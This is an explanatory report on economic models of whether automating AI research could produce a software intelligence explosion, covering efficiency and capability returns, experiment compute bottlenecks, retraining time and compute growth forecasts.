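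### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Jones calculates the immediate effect of a given improvement in AI but leaves out the feedback from research to better AI. Tadepalli includes that feedback in a model with separate tasks. The standard law of motion treats researchers as interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

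The model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Compute here means only the chips that run AI workers. Multiplying the number of these chips by efficiency gives the available AI labour, X, which Tadepalli measures in equivalents of human researchers. The model holds the numbers of chips and human staff fixed.

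Applying Tadepalli's formula at σ = 0.5 shows why research needs both. The figures are again multiples of what people would achieve alone.

| AI labour compared with human staff | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

With half of research tasks automated, going from 10 to 1,000 AI workers per human barely increases total research input, because people can't keep up with the other half. With only ten AI workers per human, raising the automated share of tasks (f) from 90% to 99% also barely increases it, because the same AI workers have more tasks to cover. Past a certain point, people go back to helping with automated tasks. Total research input can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI (L + X).

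Better technology raises both capability and efficiency. Writing S for its level, Tadepalli assumes

1 − f = S^(−μ)

X = c × Z × S^η

where Z is the number of chips and c is a constant. A 1% rise in S shrinks the human share of tasks by about μ% and raises AI labour by about η%. The limit set by AI labour therefore grows in line with S^η, and the limit set by human tasks grows in line with S^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research input follows whichever grows more slowly. Putting each limit into the law of motion gives two conditions for progress to keep accelerating:

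efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are r from the previous section, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the human-task limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

An explosion requires both to exceed 1. If efficiency alone improves fast enough, the tasks that still need humans come to limit the pace of research, even as they become fewer, which economists call a Baumol effect. If capability alone improves fast enough, AI can do more and more tasks, but the AI workforce grows too slowly to overcome diminishing returns.

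In Tadepalli's model, the automated share of AI research, f, never quite reaches 100%, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. Eth and Davidson's analysis for Forethought starts from full automation. An advantage of Tadepalli's model is that people can observe the speed of automation today.

The two conditions describe only the long run, so progress can accelerate for a while even if both fail. In the middle row of the table, going from 50% to 90% automation multiplies research input by 14, whatever happens later. Two METR researchers (2026), in a note on a related economics paper, list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute. They don't consider the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. For a near-term milestone such as AC, a temporary acceleration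 may matter more than whether an explosion eventually follows.

This also explains why Jones emphasises the automated share while Tadepalli emphasises efficiency. When people still do half the work, extra AI labour adds almost nothing, and faster progress depends mainly on automating more of the work. Once AI does 99% of it, the amount of AI labour largely determines the pace of research.

### Putting numbers on the two conditions

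Both returns can be calculated by dividing a growth rate by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that research staff has grown at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, based on headcount at the leading companies since late 2022. Efficiency has grown at about 0.92 a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has rated its own work in 378 categories but released only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The remaining step is to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks.

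For this Tadepalli took 96 tasks that METR had timed skilled people doing, and fitted a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail, to the tasks above four hours. The fitted tail index, k, is 1.31. This means that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the human work still remaining. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to growing compute. With σ at 0.61,

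capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Capability seems to have plenty of room to spare, but the fit relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none longer than 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead lowers k to 0.52, so that each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns then fall to about 1.4. Keeping k at 1.31 but setting σ to 0 has almost the same effect. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, and the condition fails.

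Anthropic's figures suggest slower automation than the time horizon does. Between March and August 2026, the human share of its research work fell from 99% to 74%, a rate of 0.7 a year, whereas Tadepalli's inputs imply 2.5. Using 0.7 would put capability returns just below 1. The comparison is rough because AI may be able to do more of the work than Anthropic has given it, and five months is a short period.

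To see how much the uncertainties matter together, Tadepalli ran 200,000 Monte Carlo draws.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of draws. Only efficiency falls short in another 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it reflects input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the lower of the two is more robust, and it holds in 80% of draws. The median draw has capability returns of only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baseline values than above them.

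Tadepalli drew the inputs independently, although faster algorithmic progress would probably raise both efficiency and capability. Correlating them could raise the 49% figure, but not above 56%, the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs, since knowing that efficiency is high enough doesn't settle whether an explosion occurs if capability might fall short. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

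On its own, k accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, but it can still affect forecast dates. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, going from 90% to 99% automation takes 11 months when k is 1.31 and more than two years when k is 0.52.

Lowering efficiency returns by about 6%, to 1, changes the baseline result from explosion to no explosion. The effect on dates is gradual, however. With β at 1, ten doublings of efficiency take 8.1 times as long as the first doubling when r is 1.07, and 10 times as long when r is exactly 1. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency, since capability returns would have to fall by 71% to have the same effect as the 6% cut. But if true efficiency returns are at the top of their interval, they would have to fall by 60% rather than 6%.

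### Why estimates of efficiency progress disagree

Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 combines four estimates that other researchers made by different methods. The last column shows what efficiency returns would be if each estimate were right on its own.

| What the estimate tracks | Growth a year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed science score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
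| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first estimate is the closest to the quantity used in the model, because it measures the efficiency of running AI systems rather than training them. It is based on the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for hardware improvements. Efficiency rose 3.2-fold per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate covers only a small group of open-weight models from April 2024 to November 2025.

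Without such adjustments, prices have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test. Some of that drop comes from cheaper chips and pricing decisions. Developers can also spend more compute on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which a company with fixed hardware would struggle to find.

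The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without individual improvements. Those improvements account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed most of that gain, a factor of 2,700. Setting them aside leaves a gain of only 2.6-fold in 11 years. Including them would give a continuous growth rate of about 0.8 a year, much closer to the other estimates.

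So the tenfold disagreement is mostly about whether to count gains that depend on scale. If hardware were fixed, ideas like the transformer would stop becoming more valuable, but new ideas could still bring large gains at today's scale. As estimates for an explosion, 0.09 is therefore probably too pessimistic and 0.8 too optimistic.

The weights are also a judgement, and changing them can reverse the baseline conclusion. Weighting all four estimates equally gives growth of 0.79 and efficiency returns of 0.92, while leaving out the lowest estimate gives 1.26. The simulation's 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest estimate. If the running-cost estimate is right, roughly three quarters of draws would pass the efficiency test. If the lowest estimate is right, almost none would.

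Tadepalli calls the data weak and "somewhat cobbled together". The figures for growth in staff and in running efficiency, for instance, come from different periods. The model's most important omission is experiment compute. Counting it as a research input would raise the denominator from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower efficiency returns to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the upper end of the range for research inputs, but this doesn't show what happens when a shortage of experiments holds back an abundant AI workforce.

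The model also treats AI that surpasses the best humans at a task as just more efficient at it. This leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The model doesn't cover a company that has automated all its research either, because in the model humans always have some tasks left to do.

AI companies hold much of the data that could improve these estimates, and METR's researchers want them to release more of it. The researchers are most uncertain about how much an increase in model capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. Tadepalli also wants better measurements of how fast efficiency is growing and how it responds to research effort.

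### When hardware research joins the loop

AI can also speed up research into chips, which Tadepalli rules out by assuming a fixed stock of hardware. As an invented example, suppose that AI does all the research in both software and chips, and that a doubling of cumulative effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone. But AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.1 times and progress accelerates.

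*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which research in one raises the productivity of research in others. It combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that growth becomes infinite in the equations, so the date is more useful as a sign of rapid acceleration than as a literal forecast.

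The six years also start from complete automation of software research, a step that is hard to skip under the 1/(1 − f) rule. Davidson and colleagues find that remaining human tasks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's capability condition. Adding hardware makes it easier for AI labour to outgrow diminishing returns, which weakens the case that slow progress in software efficiency would prevent an explosion. It does less to bring the start forward, because better chips can't do the tasks that still need people.

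## Experiment compute as a bottleneck

Even an AI that can do every research task has to test its ideas by experiment. Researchers usually test a change to a training method by training one model with it and another without it, which ties up chips. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 tests a month and its researchers come up with 200 ideas. Ten times as many researchers would come up with 2,000 ideas, but the company could still test only the most promising 100 that month.

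Training the final model and running the AI workers need chips too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count these as separate inputs from experiment compute, because a shortage of any one of them can hold back progress. A company short of experiments can take chips away from its AI workers, but only up to its total stock. (Companies also keep buying chips, and slower growth in that supply would tighten the limit.)

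### What extra labour is worth without extra chips

Economists often describe two inputs that only partly replace each other with this formula:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, human and AI together, and K is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the research depends on labour. The exponent ρ sets how easily labour and compute replace each other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution through σ = 1/(1−ρ). (This σ is between labour and compute, whereas Tadepalli's was between human and AI tasks.) Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute if ρ is above 0, but not if ρ is below 0. At exactly 0, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), the form METR uses, in which extra labour always raises output, but by a smaller percentage than labour grows.

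Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research with a = 0.5. L and K are both set to 1 today, and K is held constant. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research input can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ). The table gives research input as a multiple of today's.

| ρ | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
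|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A company that doubled its research staff could hardly tell from the resulting speed-up which row of the table applied to it. Even with ten times the labour, the speed-ups in the top two rows differ by only about 10%, a gap that uncertainty about other parameters easily hides. For example, tenfold labour speeds up progress 2.9-fold both when λ, the duplication exponent, is 0.91 and ρ is 0, and when λ is 1 and ρ is −0.15. Modellers' values for λ differ by far more than 0.09, so the modest speed-ups that companies can measure today are weak evidence about whether progress could eventually become a hundred or a million times as fast.

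This uncertainty has a limited effect on forecasts of near milestones. If AI has multiplied research labour only about tenfold by the time it reaches AC, choosing −0.15 rather than 0 changes the date little. The choice matters more for forecasts of superintelligence if reaching it requires progress to stay fast while labour grows a thousandfold or more.

The ceiling also depends on the weight a. If companies divide their research spending efficiently, a equals labour's current share of that spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, so a is about one third. The ceiling then drops from 102 to 15 at ρ = −0.15, and from 4 to 2.25 at ρ = −0.5.

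For the feedback loop, the key quantity is how much research input rises when labour alone rises by 1%. At ρ = 0 this is always a%, so with a = 0.5 and experiment compute fixed, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2, rather than 1, where r measures the returns to labour and compute growing together. If ρ is negative, this threshold rises as labour outgrows compute. After a tenfold rise in labour, it is 2.4 at ρ = −0.15 and 4.2 at ρ = −0.5. After a thousandfold rise, it is 3.8 and 33 respectively. An acceleration can therefore start and then die out even if r doesn't change. Cunningham and colleagues make the general point that feedback strong enough to sustain an acceleration today may not stay that strong, because bottlenecks weaken it.

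### Borrowing ρ from the rest of the economy

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labour and physical capital run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed of AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's. Epoch AI has used a value from American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ about −0.4. With equal weights, that value caps progress at roughly six times today's speed. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

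Forethought thinks these figures exaggerate the bottleneck. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Most of the studies also measure effects within a year or so. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because firms redesign their production to suit the inputs they have, which is the kind of explanation Charles Jones has proposed. Fast-thinking AI workers might complete such a redesign in days or weeks.

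The studies also compare only different numbers of workers, not different levels of ability. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. These are only eight guesses, but they suggest that better researchers get more out of the same chips, which a count of workers would miss.

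Forethought's remaining argument infers ρ from the limit on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. Forethought finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers starting work today could speed it up at most tenfold, and doubts even a limit of 30, so it settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The AI Futures Model's default also falls in this range. At −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research input by 10, compared with 32 at ρ = 0, and a 100,000-fold rise multiplies it by 20, compared with 316. Forethought therefore expects compute to become a bottleneck only late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year on fixed hardware.

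The objections to using manufacturing data seem right, but they are better evidence that ρ is unknown than that it is close to 0. The argument from the ceiling depends on an intuition about hypothetical researchers and on the assumption that a is 0.5. If a is one third, a ρ of −0.2 implies a ceiling of 7.6, which Forethought would reject. A ceiling of 30 would then require a ρ of about −0.12. A sceptic could also accept a low ceiling, as Forethought acknowledges.

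### Estimating σ from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that period. This should have led companies to use many more chips per employee if chips can replace researchers, but should have made little difference if research needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu therefore regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of pay to the price of compute, and took the slope as their estimate of σ.

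They did this in two versions. One measures compute in raw computations. The other measures it in frontier experiments, meaning the number of times the company could repeat its largest training run with its research compute. The regression in this version also controls for the size of that run. The table shows their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
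|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A σ of 2.58 means that labour and compute are strong substitutes. When pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much research compute per employee. A σ below zero is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu also ran Monte Carlo simulations, which give larger standard errors of 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. Even with these errors, 2.58 is more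 than two standard errors above 1, and −0.10 is more than two below it.

The two versions give different results because they imply opposite trends in the price of compute relative to pay. A single computation got much cheaper relative to pay, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay did. Over the same period, staff took a shrinking share of research spending and compute a growing one. In the raw-compute version, companies were therefore shifting their spending toward compute as it got cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. In the frontier-experiments version, they were spending a larger share on compute even though it was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

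Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed σ, and doing so changed σ a great deal.

The research compute figures are the weakest part of the data. The news site The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their data therefore imply that each company always had enough research compute for a third of a frontier-sized experiment. The frontier-experiments version depends on this number, which never varies, and Whitfill and Wu warn that that version's result could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

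The raw-compute result is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 300. This σ is only about one standard error below 1, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether there is a ceiling.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether σ is above or below 1 almost entirely determines whether an explosion can happen on fixed hardware. Above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. At exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1. Below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they think is fairly implausible. But these are conditions for endless acceleration. A σ of 0.87 doesn't meet them, yet research could still become a hundred times as fast before reaching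 a ceiling. For most forecasts, the height of that ceiling matters more than whether it exists.

Chan and colleagues still relied on these estimates in September 2026 and called the evidence on compute mixed. Cunningham and colleagues have since calibrated the whole feedback loop without isolating the effect of experiments. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. They also ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI workers. These figures would help researchers estimate a, and a few years of data would replace the constant ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

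### Do useful experiments have to grow?

Forethought builds on Eth and Davidson's point that better software lets each experiment use less compute, and argues that the input to research is experiments rather than chips. On this view, both inputs to research would grow during an intelligence explosion, and the original objection would fail because it holds one of them fixed.

The reply only works if tests on models of a given ability stay informative. Suppose a company needs to test ideas on models 1% the size of its frontier model. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, a test of the old size needs half as many chips. But the company also uses the new algorithms to train a better frontier model, and a test at 1% of the new model's size still needs 1% of the chips used for the full run. Whitfill and Wu note that efficiency gains cancel out in this way, as do Chan and colleagues.

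The transformer showed only small gains in small runs, which suggests that experiments have to grow along with training runs. Eth and Davidson add that hardware growth may have kept easy discoveries available, because at each new scale researchers could try algorithms that nobody had yet tried there. If hardware stopped growing, new scales would no longer provide these easy discoveries.

Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it didn't. This is a good argument against the extreme case of σ = 0. It is weaker against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time and may have made up for the lost experiments.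 The relevant number is also how many experiments a leading company could run, which may have fallen less if the leaders held a growing share of the world's chips.

Much of the disagreement depends on one quantity in Whitfill and Wu's model, x, which measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of the frontier run is as good as a full-sized one, x is 1,000, and a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant x, however large, leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged, because today's rate of progress already includes its benefit. People sometimes cite OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 from much smaller models as evidence that compute won't be a bottleneck, but those predictions show how far humans could already extrapolate, not that x will keep growing. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have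 to keep learning to extrapolate from smaller tests, going from a thousandth of the frontier run's size to a ten-thousandth and then a hundred-thousandth. If x grew in step with AI labour, useful experiments would too, and the fixed supply of chips would no longer be a bottleneck.

Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but they regard the question as open. Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether small-scale results hold in large runs, which would provide direct evidence on this question.

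### Getting more from each experiment

Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could also waste less compute by finding bugs and design flaws before an experiment starts, choosing experiments more carefully, and stopping each one as soon as its outcome is clear. The AIs could then study each result in more depth and combine it with everything learned before. Human researchers skip much of this because their time is scarce.

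The value of these savings depends on whether they continue. If half of all tests fail because of avoidable mistakes, eliminating the mistakes doubles the number of useful tests, but only once. The sceptic in Forethought's account accepts that AI would optimise experiments but points out that ideas keep getting harder to find, so once the optimising is done, each new idea takes more experiments than the last and progress on fixed hardware slows. A one-off gain can still shift forecast dates a great deal, since using chips ten times more efficiently would raise any compute ceiling tenfold.

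Researchers could also get around the compute bottleneck through work that needs few large runs, such as prompting. Forethought stresses that AI needs only one good route to improvement. In the production function, the scarcest input limits total output, but researchers can abandon a route that needs too much compute and take another. Eth and Davidson even consider a move away from machine learning, towards systems that AI designs explicitly instead of training.

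Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is sceptical about the route that needs the least compute, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns the tools around itself. Each round can take seconds, but the tools account for only a small part of the AI's research ability, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself never changes. Low-compute routes would therefore have to supply most of what large training runs now provide, and there is little evidence so far on whether they can.

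### Why training time is a separate limit

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, researchers would still have to train a new model that uses what they learned, and the largest training runs take three months or more. Adding AI workers doesn't by itself shorten a run.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these three months with a gap of one to two years between frontier models. Take 12 months of research followed by three months of training. If research becomes ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, so new models arrive only 3.6 times as often. With infinitely fast research they would arrive five times as often. This can happen even when r is well above 1, because r describes how much research each improvement takes and leaves out the wait before the improvement is in use. (The example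 overstates the delay somewhat, since research can continue during training.)

Forethought calculates how much more software progress is needed if companies use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, so that training speeds up as much as research does. In its median case, software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, for a total of about six. Research still accelerates, but each doubling of its speed takes about 20% more software progress.

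Retraining slows progress more when acceleration is fast. If research speed doubled with every doubling of software, retraining would raise the requirement from one software doubling to two. In an intermediate case, where research speed doubles every 2.6 software doublings, Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold speed-up in 17 months. Raising the 2.6 to 3.6 to account for retraining delays the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months.

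All this assumes that companies have gradually shortened their training runs as research sped up. Forethought also simulates a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long and software is improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. Half the compute then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuously retraining the model. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the equations, a proxy for reaching some distant limit.

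| Software doublings needed to double research speed | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. In the middle row it adds 11 months, which is a large change for anyone planning around a takeoff of a few months but small next to the decades that separate some forecasts. The first run's length accounts for six of those 11 months, so it would help to know how long training runs will be when full automation arrives. The simulation leaves out improvements that need no retraining, so the true delay could be shorter.

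Forethought's equations allow training time to shrink towards zero, but Ord thinks some minimum is much more likely. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds for redesigning a model's tools, through months for a better training method, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips. Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough. A fixed minimum rules this out, however much each generation improves on the last.

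A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a minimum doubling time can delay forecast dates. AI researchers double the speed of their own computers, first in two years and then in half as long each time, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months (an invented figure). The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that computers become 16 times as fast every year, and this rate stays constant. Ten doublings take five and a quarter years and thirty take ten and a quarter, whereas either would take just under four years without the minimum.

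The minimum generation time has no effect until the loop is already fast, so it can hardly delay AC. Its later effect depends on how much each generation improves AI. Ord finds it plausible that each generation would improve AI by a similar proportion, which gives the steady exponential in the example. If the proportional gains grew with each generation, growth would keep accelerating even with three-month generations, but it would not reach infinity. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

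## Limits on chips, power, money and data

Many of the calculations so far hold a company's stock of chips fixed to isolate what software can do alone, but companies keep buying chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anyone who extends recent trends in AI ability implicitly assumes that such growth will continue.

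If growth in computing power slows, forecast dates move later for two reasons. Training runs grow more slowly, so each new model is less capable than past trends would imply. Researchers also run fewer experiments and find fewer algorithmic improvements, so even a training run of a given size produces a weaker model.

### What happens when compute growth halves

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, combines the two effects in one equation. If g is the growth rate of compute, then in the long run

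growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and r, the returns to research effort, represents experiments. Since r is about 0.95 for OpenAI, larger training runs and experiments matter almost equally.

Halving g therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, for example, g would halve, and a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would start doubling every 14 months.

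This result requires compute and time horizon to have grown at steady rates in the past, which they roughly did between 2019 and 2025. It also requires companies to split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. The strongest assumption is that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers make no difference. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that if human researchers are included as an input, halving compute growth would still reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%, rather than 50%.

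γ must also stay constant as models grow. One test of this compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. However, the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the test covered only two families. The Qwen time horizons were also estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

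More recent data fit the theory less well. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every seven months in the paper, but compute growth hasn't sped up to match. Something else has probably contributed to the faster doubling, which weakens the case that slower compute growth would slow the time horizon in proportion.

### The delays in OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker projected OpenAI's future compute from the company's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chip price-performance would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

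An AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but only about two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the progress still to be made when it begins. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 under the old trend would slip by one year, and one expected at the start of 2031 would slip by three. Milestones that require longer tasks or higher reliability would slip more because more of the progress toward them would come after the slowdown begins.

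The delay also depends heavily on whether γ stays constant. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker let γ fall as training runs grow, in line with the slight flattening in their data, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. This large increase comes from a curve fitted to only 30 data points.

### Allowing AI researchers to speed up progress

The model assumes that only experiments improve algorithms, so a million AI researchers would achieve no more than a hundred would. This rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that, if an explosion did occur, their forecast would hold only until it began.

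To see how much the exclusion matters, suppose that AI does all the research labour and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to both software efficiency and the number of chips. Labour has a weight a in research input and experiment compute has a weight of 1 − a, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If feedback isn't strong enough for an explosion, software growth settles at

growth rate of software = r × g / (1 − a × r)

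When a is one third and r is 0.95, software grows 1.39 times as fast as compute, compared with 0.95 times in the original model, so the time horizon grows 23% faster. But halving g still halves the time horizon's long-run growth rate, so moderate feedback makes milestones arrive sooner, but a slowdown would still delay them.

If a × r is above 1, the formula no longer applies. Software progress then accelerates even if the company never buys another chip, and slower compute growth only reduces the acceleration. In either case, AI's gradual takeover of research tasks can temporarily speed up progress, which might offset a compute slowdown.

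Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If that forecast is right, a compute slowdown starting in 2028 would be too late to delay SAR, but it could still delay superintelligence.

### How fast compute is growing now

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 but has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

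If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will fall towards the same rate. It may already be close: *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales figures.

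The leading companies are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, because the amount of computing a dollar buys varies. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

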